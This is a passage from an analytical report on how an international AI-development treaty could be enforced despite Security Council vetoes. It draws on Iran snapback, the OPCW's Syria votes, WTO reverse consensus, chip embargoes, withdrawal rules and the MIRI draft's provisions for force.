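The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China supported the resolution, the United States, Britain and France opposed it, and the ten elected members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes and got two, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. An investigation is the kind of Chapter VI measure on which parties to a dispute should abstain. On that reading, neither Russia nor the United States should have voted, though their abstaining would not have changed the result.

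Most governments evidently found the accusation unconvincing, and Russia's evidence did not show a weapons programme, so the case is little guide to how the Council would treat a strong complaint. It does show why a treaty needs someone to test the evidence first. Russia was the accuser and had an interest in justifying its invasion of Ukraine, yet both it and the United States would have sat on the commission. Outsiders would have been unlikely to believe that commission's finding, whether it cleared or convicted the accused.

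An AI complaint without a technical finding would probably end the same way. If the United States accused China based on intercepted messages it would not share, elected members could abstain because they had no way to judge the accusation. Abstaining would be harder if the treaty's own inspectors had already counted the chips.

### How snapback reversed the veto

If the Council lifts sanctions in return for good behaviour and the state later cheats, restoring them normally takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. In September 2013 the Council decided unanimously that Syria would face measures under Chapter VII if it broke its promise to give up chemical weapons, but imposing those measures still required another vote. In February 2017, nine members voted for sanctions, and Russia and China vetoed them.

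The 2015 Iran deal prevented a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions by including snapback, a rule that restores sanctions automatically unless a new Council vote keeps them lifted. The Council unanimously adopted the rule in Resolution 2231 in July 2015, with Russia and China voting in favor.

Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains the procedure for restoring sanctions on Iran. Any state in the deal can notify the Council that it believes another is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments, which starts a 30-day clock. The Council must then vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. Unless the Council adopts the resolution within the 30 days, all the old sanctions return.

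Resolution 2231 made the veto work against Iran. Russia could normally have protected Iran by vetoing sanctions, but under the resolution it needed nine votes to continue sanctions relief, and the United States, Britain or France could still veto that. Germany, a party to the deal without a permanent seat, could start the process of restoring sanctions. To be sure that sanctions would return, it would have needed one of those three vetoes or seven members who declined to support relief.

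The first attempt to use snapback failed. In August 2020 the United States notified the Council that Iran was in breach, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Most other members replied that the United States had given up that status by leaving the deal in 2018. The Council's president took no action, and the other members did not treat the UN sanctions as restored.

France, Germany and Britain tried again to restore sanctions on 28 August 2025. They said that Iran had more than forty times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, and that inspectors could not account for its most highly enriched material. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue sanctions relief, while nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions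 Relief*. The resolution was five votes short of passing, so the Western vetoes made no difference. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months, by the same vote, and the old sanctions returned on 27 September.

### Why Russia and China disputed the result

Russia's representative insisted, in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025), that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". In the Foreign Ministry statement circulated by Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, Russia gives two main reasons. It says the Europeans skipped the deal's own dispute procedure, although they say they started it in 2020. It also says they broke the deal themselves by going along with American sanctions and by keeping their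 own restrictions after October 2023, when they should have lifted them. Russia and China later added that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that any remaining sanctions ended with it.

Britain answered that the resolution requires only a notification from a participant, which seems right from the resolution's wording. But the deal also calls for the accuser to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure, and it does not specify whether a procedure opened and then left idle for five years is enough. The argument about expiry is weaker. Under the deal, the resolution would end on that date only if the old sanctions had not come back, so the argument works only if the snapback was already invalid for some other reason.

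The dispute had practical consequences because sanctions need people to administer them. The Council's committee on Iran has had no chair since the sanctions returned. Russia and China rejected eight candidates for its expert panel in April 2026, and on 17 September they vetoed a resolution, supported by eleven members, to extend the panel's mandate (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026)). Britain maintained that the sanctions still bound every UN member. Security Council Report had noted a year earlier that some analysts expected such obstruction.

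Snapback could restore the old sanctions resolutions on Iran without Russian and Chinese consent, but restoring the means of monitoring them required that consent. China, which had been buying most of Iran's exported oil, does not accept that the resolutions are in force. Iran still refuses to admit inspectors to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and snapback did not change that. An AI treaty that copied snapback should give the monitoring staff a permanent mandate and a fixed budget, and specify who appoints a chair if the members cannot agree.

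### Whether a permanent member would accept snapback

Iran accepted snapback because it was under UN sanctions and wanted them lifted. The United States and China are not under UN sanctions, so a similar mechanism for an AI treaty would require the Security Council to adopt new sanctions against its own permanent members. These would take effect after a notification unless a later vote stopped them. Any permanent member could veto the resolution that created them.

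Each would also be giving its rival the power to impose UN sanctions on it without any other government's support. Washington could notify the Council that China had broken the AI treaty, then veto any resolution to stop the sanctions. All UN members would then have a duty to apply them, whatever the evidence. Beijing could do the same to the United States. The threat of retaliation might discourage justified notifications as well as frivolous ones.

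A better version would accept a notification only after the treaty's inspectors or a neutral panel had confirmed the breach. It could also limit the automatic penalty to a modest one, such as a ban on new chip shipments until inspectors gained access. The thirty-day period would have to be shorter too, since a forbidden training run could finish before it ended.

Even a snapback rule seems very unlikely at present. President Trump opposes what he calls globalist regulation of AI, China treats the only snapback so far as void, and the permanent members have never agreed to such a rule against themselves. The United States could get part of the effect without needing China's vote in the Council by easing its own chip controls if China complied and restoring them if China cheated. However, this would enforce the treaty only against China.

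### An empty threat, or the price of membership

If everyone knows that China or the United States can veto any penalty, the threat of referral should not deter either of them. The veto may even do some harm, because a government that escapes condemnation can present the failed resolution as an acquittal, and other states can use the deadlock as an excuse to do nothing. Russia's protection of Syria suggests that this harm extends to cases where a major power shields another country. On this view, treaty designers who refer serious violations to the Council are choosing a procedure they know will fail in the most important cases.

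Defenders of the veto reply that without it major powers would stay out of the Council, leaving it too weak to be worth referring anything to. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, never had the United States as a member. Japan, Germany and Italy left it in the 1930s, and its expulsion of the Soviet Union in December 1939 did not stop the Soviet attack on Finland. At the San Francisco conference that finished the UN Charter in 1945, Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft to show the smaller countries that rejecting the veto would destroy the Charter. The veto also keeps the Council from ordering states into a war with a nuclear power. No plausible AI violation would justify an attack on China that other states were legally required to support.

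The defence is persuasive about force, though the veto has not kept permanent members from fighting wars of their own. It is much less persuasive about investigations, because sending an engineer to count servers does not risk nuclear war, and the Yalta compromise was meant to stop a great power from blocking an inquiry into its own disputes. An AI treaty can restore the distinction between force and investigation by leaving inspections and findings to its own staff and asking the Council only for what no other body can provide. It would lose little by also referring a major power's violation to the Council, since the Council would certainly meet and a veto would have a small consequence. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to hold a debate after every veto, and it held one on 1 October 2026 over the Iran panel, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council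 veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

Referral would be most useful against a third country that neither the United States nor China wanted to protect. If a company moved its chips to a state outside the treaty and began a training run that alarmed both, the Council could order every UN member to stop supplying the site. It can act quickly when its permanent members agree. In August 1990 it imposed an almost complete trade embargo on Iraq four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

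## Decisions by majority when one state would block

When a veto blocks a case in the Security Council, governments can take it to a body where no single state can block a decision, such as the conference of a treaty's members or the UN General Assembly. Majority votes in these bodies have produced findings against permanent members and their allies, and a few penalties. The accused state has rarely changed its behavior because of the vote alone.

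### The chemical weapons votes on Syria

In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint team of the UN and the OPCW to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed Syrian forces for four attacks and Islamic State for two. Russia vetoed a renewal of the team's mandate in October 2017 and two more in November. The last proposal, which Japan put forward on 17 November, would have extended the mandate for 30 days while members discussed the team's methods. Twelve members supported it, Russia and Bolivia opposed it and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). Russia's veto blocked the proposal, and the mandate ran out at midnight. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the team's work had fundamental flaws.

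Supporters of the investigation then took it to the OPCW, whose conference gives every party one vote. If the members cannot agree on a matter of substance, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting decides. Abstentions do not count, so a proposal passes if it gets at least twice as many yes votes as no votes. Eleven governments called a special session, which approved a British proposal by 82 votes to 24 on 27 June 2018. Russia, China, India and South Africa were among the opponents, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, counted 26 abstentions. Russia would have needed 18 of the abstaining states to vote no to block the decision.

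The OPCW's decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), required the technical secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria on which the joint team had not reported. Until then, the secretariat's own investigators had established only whether chemical weapons had been used. *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018) expressed Russia's "categorical disagreement". Another Russian envoy questioned the organisation's future, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy*.

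Russia next tried to block funding for the new investigators. The OPCW's members normally agree on the budget by consensus, but in November 2018 Russia refused to accept one that included this funding. The conference held a vote and passed the budget by 99 to 27 (Sanders-Zakre, 2019, *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*). A Russian and Chinese plan to delay the investigations lost by 82 to 30. A year later the budget passed by 106 to 19 (Qantara, *Russia loses bid to block new Syria chemical weapons probe*). Russia did prevent the treaty's review conference from agreeing on a final document, the first time a review conference had ended without one, but this did not stop any investigator from working.

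In its first report, in April 2020, the new team blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks and a chlorine attack in March 2017. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the sites connected to them. Syria declared nothing, and on 21 April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the council and hold office, but left all its duties in place (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021). The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions (DW, *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*). No member had lost its rights before (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021). In November 2023 the conference added collective measures to restrict chemical transfers to Syria (OPCW, 2023).

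Besides blaming Syria, the investigators held Islamic State responsible for a mustard gas attack at Marea in 2015, Arab News reported. That finding makes it harder to dismiss them as a tool against Damascus. But they were very slow. Their fifth report, in January 2026, concerned a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita that had injured 35 named people in October 2016 (EEAS's *Syria* (2026)).

None of this made Bashar al-Assad's government give up its remaining weapons. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government opened undeclared sites where inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Syria originally had to complete every measure on the Executive Council's list to regain its voting rights. In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the conference let the council weigh Syria's progress instead, and added that its decision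 set no precedent. The council restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Newsday (2026).

Russia has also faced a smaller penalty. In 2023 it lost its seat on the Executive Council, with 65 of the 66 votes it needed. In November 2026 it failed to regain the seat, its fourth failure in as many years, with 46 votes, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). No one had to prove a violation, because governments can vote against a candidate for any reason. The If Anyone Builds It draft would rule out the same penalty in an AI treaty, because it reserves council seats for the five permanent members.

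### A monitoring team without a UN mandate

Russia ended another UN investigation on 28 March 2024, when it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. That October the United States and ten of its allies and partners set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do similar work. The Security Council did not create the team, so no Council vote can close it.

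The team cannot demand entry to any country. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) relied on information from the eleven governments and on open sources. The team sent advance notice to 35 countries and included replies that contained new information. The report estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 labourers abroad, nearly all in China and Russia, who earned $450–800 million for its weapons programmes in 2025, according to MSMT's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*. The upper estimate of worker numbers is almost three times the lower one, which is unsurprising given that investigators cannot visit the two main host countries.

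North Korea called the report illegal (The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026)). In late October the eleven governments and the European Union cited the team's findings in a statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)). Most of the governments using the findings already agreed with one another. The old UN panel's eight experts included one from China and one from Russia, and a report that those two had signed was much harder to dismiss.

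A similar team could watch China's AI industry if Beijing stopped cooperating with a treaty. The United States and its allies have the satellites, and several make chips or the machines that print them. A team to watch the United States would be harder to assemble, because many of the governments with the best intelligence are American allies. China could publish its own findings, but third countries would then have to choose between two partisan reports.

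### What the General Assembly can do

All 193 UN members have a vote in the General Assembly, which decides important questions by a two-thirds majority. It can recommend sanctions but cannot require states to impose them. Its binding decisions concern the UN's own affairs, such as the budget and elections to UN bodies.

The Assembly gave itself a way around the veto in November 1950 with the Uniting for Peace resolution. The United States proposed it after the Soviet Union ended a boycott of the Security Council and could again block action over the Korean War. If a veto stops the Council from acting on a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, the Assembly can recommend collective measures. Nine members of the Council or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency session within 24 hours. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so no permanent member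 can veto it.

The earliest use against a large power resembles a chip embargo. In February 1951 the Assembly found that China had committed aggression by sending troops to fight in Korea, and in May it recommended that states stop selling China arms, petroleum and other strategic goods. The embargo passed 47 to 0, with the Soviet bloc refusing to take part. The Assembly was getting around the Soviet veto, since Beijing did not yet hold China's UN seat. Many governments followed the recommendation, but each decided how strictly, and Britain loosened its controls in 1957.

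In 1956 Britain and France backed down after the General Assembly voted against them, though financial pressure from the United States probably mattered more than the vote. The two countries had attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and, as permanent members, vetoed the Security Council's response. On 2 November an emergency session of the Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5. British and French troops stopped fighting four days later and withdrew before Christmas. The United States had voted with the majority, and it refused to help Britain support the falling pound until the troops left.

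Nobody had comparable leverage over Russia in 2022. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that it withdraw, but Russia continued the war. In April the Assembly voted 93 to 24 to suspend Russia from the UN Human Rights Council. The suspension took effect because the Assembly elects the council's members. Russia then announced that it was leaving the council.

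The rule that the Assembly must debate every veto dates from the same month. The Assembly's president has to convene the meeting within ten working days of the veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the matter. The United States, Britain and France were among the rule's sponsors. The rule requires only a debate, so the permanent member faces criticism but the Assembly need not vote on anything.

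The Assembly can also create investigative bodies. In December 2016 it voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria for future trials. After a veto, it could set up a similar body for AI and recommend that states stop supplying chips to the violator. The recommendation might help the few governments that control the supply justify an export ban at home, if they wanted one.

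### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) removed the losing state's veto more completely than any arms treaty has. Before 1995, a panel's ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing state could block it. The WTO replaced this with reverse consensus, under which a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The same rule covers the creation of a panel and permission to retaliate with tariffs.

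Both the United States and China obeyed unwelcome rulings on issues they cared about. In November 2003 the WTO's appeal judges found American steel tariffs illegal, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. In 2014 China lost a case over its limits on rare earth exports, and it dropped its quotas at the start of 2015. Its new controls in 2025 suggest that the ruling did not settle the matter permanently, but for a decade the system had held both countries to its decisions.

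Members appointed the Appellate Body's seven judges by ordinary consensus, so any one member could block an appointment. Three judges heard each appeal. The United States complained that the judges exceeded their authority, missed deadlines and treated their earlier rulings as binding precedents. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, so the body could no longer hear appeals.

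A state that loses a World Trade Organization dispute can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because the appeals court has no judges to hear the case. The United States did this in January 2023, after a panel rejected its claim that national security justified its steel tariffs. The European Union, China and other members agreed in 2020 to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined. In 2025 it was still rejecting a proposal from 130 members to start filling the court's vacant seats.

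An AI treaty could apply reverse consensus to the findings of a neutral panel. If the panel found that China had hidden a large cluster, the finding would stand unless every council member, including the accuser, voted to set it aside. The panel is essential because without it, reverse consensus in a council of two, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, would let either country convict the other simply by refusing to withdraw its accusation.

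### How a veto returns through money and appointments

The WTO's members removed the veto over rulings but kept it over the appointment of judges. Russia and China used a similar power when they rejected candidates for the UN's Iran panel. The OPCW's Syria investigators kept working despite a comparable attempt to stop them, because the OPCW's conference could pass a budget and staff the team without Russia's agreement.

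A majority can vote through a budget, but member states may still not pay their share. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). By October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year. The organisation had used up an €8 million reserve, and its director-general planned to pause operations in December, which could delay the destruction of Syria's newly found weapons. Nothing suggests that the United States wanted to protect those weapons, but inspectors lose their travel money whatever the reason for non-payment. The UN ended 2025 with a record $1.56 billion in unpaid dues, according to The National (2026).

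The If Anyone Builds It draft is vulnerable through both its funding and its appointments. It would fund its agency on a scale derived from the UN's, under which the United States currently pays 22% and China about 20%. If either country were accused of hiding a data centre and outvoted under the treaty's rules, it could stop paying about a fifth of the inspectors' salaries. The draft also requires two thirds of the council, or ten of fifteen members, to appoint the director-general, so six members could leave the agency without a head when a four-year term ends.

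Routine clauses would solve most of these problems. The director-general could stay in office until the council chose a successor, and last year's budget could continue until members passed a new one. The agency would need a reserve of about 42% of its annual budget, collected before the first dispute, to operate for a year in which neither the United States nor China paid. None of these clauses could force either country to keep paying, so other members would have to be ready to cover the shortfall.

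### Russia and the ozone treaty

Russia, a major power, accepted pressure from a majority in the 1990s under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Industrialised countries had to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1 January 1996. In May 1995 Russia, whose economy had collapsed along with the Soviet Union, warned that it would miss the deadline and asked for more time.

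A committee of ten parties, two from each region, examined the case. It treated the warning as a report of non-compliance, which a party may make about itself, and asked Russia for data and a plan. That December the full meeting of the parties endorsed international aid for Russia but tied it to progress on the plan. Over Russia's objection, the meeting also restricted its CFC exports largely to other former Soviet states.

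The money came mainly from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that gave Russia about $60 million for the phase-out. Several governments later paid extra to close the factories. Russia stopped making CFCs in December 2000, almost five years late, and in the meantime smugglers sold Russian CFCs in the West. Russia nevertheless closed the factories and stayed in the treaty.

The circumstances were unusually favorable because Russia had admitted the problem, it needed the money, and its CFC plants had little military value. Neither the United States nor China would give up a lead in AI for $60 million. For China, the closest equivalent would be staged access to advanced chips. It is hard to think of anything comparable that the other parties could offer the United States. The ozone committee's approach is easier to copy. It asked why Russia was failing to comply and what would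 help, which Russia could answer without admitting bad faith.

### If the outvoted state leaves

The main objection to majority decisions is that a major power will not let other states outvote it on its own security. It may refuse to join, or leave after the first defeat. For example, in February 1933 the League of Nations voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report that rejected Japan's justification for seizing Manchuria. Japan's delegation walked out, and a month later its government gave notice that it would leave.

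Russia, by contrast, has stayed in the OPCW despite losing vote after vote. It called the 2018 decision illegitimate, yet was still campaigning for a council seat in 2026. But those votes concerned an ally's weapons, while Manchuria was territory that Japan meant to keep. Washington and Beijing would probably see an order to shut down their best data centres as more like Manchuria. Each would have a reason to stay in an AI treaty, since leaving would end its right to inspect the other, though a government confident of winning the race might not mind.

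One reply is to give the major powers more weight in the vote, but allocating votes by computing power would produce a lopsided result. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI clusters Epoch had recorded, and China about 15%. With those shares, the United States could block any decision that needed more than 25% of the votes, while China could block only those that needed more than 85%. The International Monetary Fund has had a similar imbalance for decades. The United States has about 16.5% of its votes, which is enough to block the most important decisions because they need 85%.

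Reserved seats are a more modest way to recognise power. As Wasil and colleagues describe, the IAEA reserves 13 of its 35 Board seats for states with advanced nuclear technology, which guarantees those states a say in decisions but does not give them a veto.

A double majority, in which a proposal must win in two groups, is another compromise. The Montreal Protocol uses one to tighten its limits on chemicals it already controls. Two thirds of the parties voting must agree, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest, and the new limits then bind all parties. An AI treaty could require a majority of all members and a majority of those that make advanced chips or chip-making machines, who would have to carry out any embargo. The second group must not be too small. If it had only two members, a majority would require both, so either could block a decision. The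 European Union guards against this in its own double majority by requiring at least four governments to block most proposals, however many people they represent.

Recusal, which bars the accused from voting on its own case, sounds like an obvious reform, but in a large council it changes surprisingly little. Suppose the United States accuses China before the fifteen-seat council of the If Anyone Builds It draft and every eligible member turns up:

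| Rule for finding China in breach | Votes needed | Other members China needs to block it |
|---|---|---|
| All vote, simple majority (the draft's rule) | 8 of 15 | 7 |
| Both countries sit out, same threshold | 8 of 13 | 6 |
| Both sit out, majority of the rest | 7 of 13 | 7 |
| All vote, two-thirds majority | 10 of 15 | 5 |
| Reverse consensus on a panel's finding | 15 of 15 to reject it | 14, including the United States |

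If the threshold stays at eight, recusing both countries helps China, just as the test-ban treaty's voting rule helps the accused. Recusal matters more under consensus, where it removes the accused's veto. The European security conference that later became the OSCE adopted "consensus minus one" in 1992 and used it to suspend Yugoslavia that July. But under this rule, one other state siding with the accused can still block a decision, and in a council of two, the accuser decides alone.

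The most promising reply is to limit majority votes to questions of fact. The OSCE requires even less than a majority. Any ten of its 57 members can appoint an expert to examine a serious human rights problem in another member state without that state's consent. In July 2022, 38 of them used this rule against Russia. The expert, German law professor Angelika Nussberger, reported in September on Russia's repressive laws. Russia did not cooperate, but the laws were public and she could read them from abroad. An expert would find it harder to judge a data centre without going inside.

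The If Anyone Builds It draft, by contrast, lets the same simple majority that finds a violation also require a country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include sabotage and military strikes. Under those rules, a major power would be foolish to treat a vote on the facts as harmless. If eight votes could establish only how many chips a building contained, and anything harsher needed a double majority, the accused would have less reason to contest the count of chips. It might still leave over the finding, as Japan did, but the finding would stay on record for any government that wanted to act on it.

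## Responses that need no international approval

A government that has evidence of a violation, whether from a treaty body's vote or from its own satellites, can respond without anyone's permission, so a veto cannot stop it. It can stop keeping its side of the treaty, withhold other things it owes the violator, refuse to trade, or withdraw from the treaty. The most forceful proposals would also allow it to attack. Every response has drawbacks for the government that uses it.

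### Suspension and countermeasures

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) covers what states may do after a material breach, which means repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run far above the threshold would qualify, but submitting a chip register a week late would not. The injured party may suspend or end a two-party treaty, while a treaty with more parties may be suspended or ended by unanimous agreement of all the others. A party acting alone may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator if the breach specially affects it, or suspend its obligations towards everyone if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example of such a radical change, because one country's restraint makes little sense once its rival has rearmed, and the same reasoning fits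 a limit on AI training.

The convention normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. A hidden site with a thousand H100s could finish three forbidden runs in that time. An AI treaty may set its own rules for breaches and could cut the notice to a few days. No court automatically decides whether a breach was material, so a government looking for an excuse could accuse its rival and resume training the same week.

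A government that suspends the treaty regains its freedom to train AI models. This is a real remedy if it joined to stop a rival from pulling ahead, but if it joined because it thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, more training would add to the danger. The rival would probably also shut out the suspending government's inspectors, as the United States did when it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors after Russia suspended New START. Suspending only part of the treaty would limit the damage. If China trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, the United States could claim the right to one training run of the same size and keep admitting Chinese inspectors.

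An injured state can also respond outside the treaty with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as breaking a trade agreement, taken to make the violator comply. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. The injured state must first call on the violator to stop, keep its response proportionate, avoid force, and end the measures once the violator complies. In 1978 France refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States responded by ordering a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and arbitrators later found that it had been entitled to do so. But if a state takes countermeasures over a suspected data centre that turns out to be a warehouse, it has itself broken the law.

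### Leaving the treaty

Most arms treaties let a party withdraw when extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the INF Treaty required six. North Korea exploited this clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect, and argued in January 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

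Withdrawal gives an injured state little more than suspension does, and it is harder to reverse. If the other parties also withdraw, the violator is freed from the treaty too. Threatening to withdraw may therefore be more useful than withdrawing.

The If Anyone Builds It draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. To make the exit safe, the departing state must use that year to hand over or disable every cluster above the sixteen-chip limit, along with its machines for making advanced chips. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still use force against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. American nuclear cooperation agreements have a milder version of this safeguard, generally letting the United States demand its material and equipment back if the buyer tests a bomb.

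A small country that had imported all its chips might comply with a requirement to dismantle them before leaving the treaty. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, would probably stop cooperating and keep its chips rather than dismantle them to leave a treaty it saw as a threat to its supreme interests. A long notice period helps only if monitors stay until it ends, because in twelve months 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations, more than a thousand times the draft's limit.

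### Chips as leverage

An embargo on chips and chip-making equipment is the sanction that best fits the offence, and a few governments can impose one without a UN vote. But much of that embargo is already in place against China. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips, and ASML has never shipped an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. These controls exist for reasons unrelated to any treaty, so China would not escape them by complying with one. The suppliers can still withhold mainly the chips that Washington licenses, older chip-printing machines, spare parts and maintenance. Governments could also target Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries over the internet, on which the US Commerce Department has issued an interim rule, according to CNAS (2025), a research institute in Washington. If a treaty began by relaxing some controls, the suppliers would have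 more to withhold later.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), of the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the supply chain is fragile enough for powerful states to block the best AI hardware for months or years. They are probably right about new chips, but an embargo would leave a country's existing chips running. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a country with the same stock of chips could, after two years, train a model that would previously have needed nine times as many. An embargo might slow a programme that needs to run 100,000 chips for ten months, but it would not help against one that can finish in 29 days with a thousand chips it already has.

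Export restrictions also cost suppliers money. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after Washington restricted the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. More than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 were to China. China can also retaliate. When the Netherlands took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, in September 2025, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants within days. Carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

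The United States is also vulnerable to an embargo, because its AI companies depend on Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and Dutch machines. But it is hard to imagine those three governments imposing one. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and the Dutch company ASML makes a key part of its light source in San Diego, so an embargo would soon stop its own production. China would try, and it produces nearly all the world's gallium and most of its refined rare earths. Withholding them would hurt American chip, car and weapons makers within months, though stockpiles and other suppliers would weaken the effect over time. China therefore has real leverage over the American economy, but much less over the chips already running in American data centres.

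### When a threat is enough

A simple model shows how much a blocked institution matters. Let p be the chance that others detect cheating in time, r the chance that they respond once they have detected it, G the gain from cheating that goes unanswered, and L the loss that the response inflicts. The cheater suffers L with probability p × r and otherwise enjoys G. Cheating does not pay if

p × r × L > (1 − p × r) × G.

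Suppose the chance of detecting a violation, p, is 0.8, and the violator's gain if it goes unpunished, G, is 10. If detection always brings a response, the loss from the penalty, L, must exceed 2.5 to deter the violation. If a veto or a divided council cuts the chance of a response, r, to 0.25, L must exceed 40, so the penalty has to be sixteen times as harsh to make up for the doubt about whether anyone will impose it. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values, but they show why a modest automatic penalty can deter better than a severe one that depends on a vote.

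Mistakes make deterrence harder. If an honest state faces a chance q that others wrongly detect cheating, it loses q × r × L on average even when it complies, so it has less reason to comply. The left side of the condition becomes (p − q) × r × L. With the same p and G, the loss must exceed:

| Chance of a response (r) | No false alarms | False alarm chance of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 24 |
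| 0.25 | 40 | 64 |

The model also treats r and L as separate, but in practice raising L tends to lower r. A harsher response usually harms the responder more and brings a greater risk of war, so the responder is less likely to carry it out. Threatening to bomb a Chinese data centre greatly raises L, but Beijing may conclude that r is close to zero.

The gain from cheating, G, may also be too large for sanctions to outweigh. If G is 1,000 instead of 10, even a certain response must inflict a loss of more than 250. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might accept any available sanction. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* argues that superintelligence would instead kill everyone, including the winner, so a government that understood this would have nothing to gain from cheating. The page presents force as a backstop against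 leaders who remain unconvinced, but those are the leaders who believe they have the most to gain.

### Protective actions in the MIRI drafts

The If Anyone Builds It draft would let any single party use force against a state or company if it has credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence. These "protective actions" include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military means. Except in emergencies, the attacker should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publish its target and its conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The executive council reviews the attack only afterwards. All parties, including the one attacked, promise not to retaliate.

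The draft sets a low bar for such evidence, because it presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits is aimed at superintelligence. A company could expose its country to an attack that is lawful under the treaty just by training DeepSeek-R1 again. Scher and colleagues' report is vaguer, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and leaving countries free to escalate to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work.

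There is a serious legal objection to the draft's reliance on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also strike first against an imminent attack. The classic test, from an American diplomatic letter of 1841, requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run is not an armed attack, and an outsider could hardly show that a particular run was about to produce one. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 to stop a future nuclear weapon, the Security Council condemned it unanimously, with the United States voting in favour. A new treaty cannot override the Charter's limits on force, because obligations under the Charter prevail over those in other treaties.

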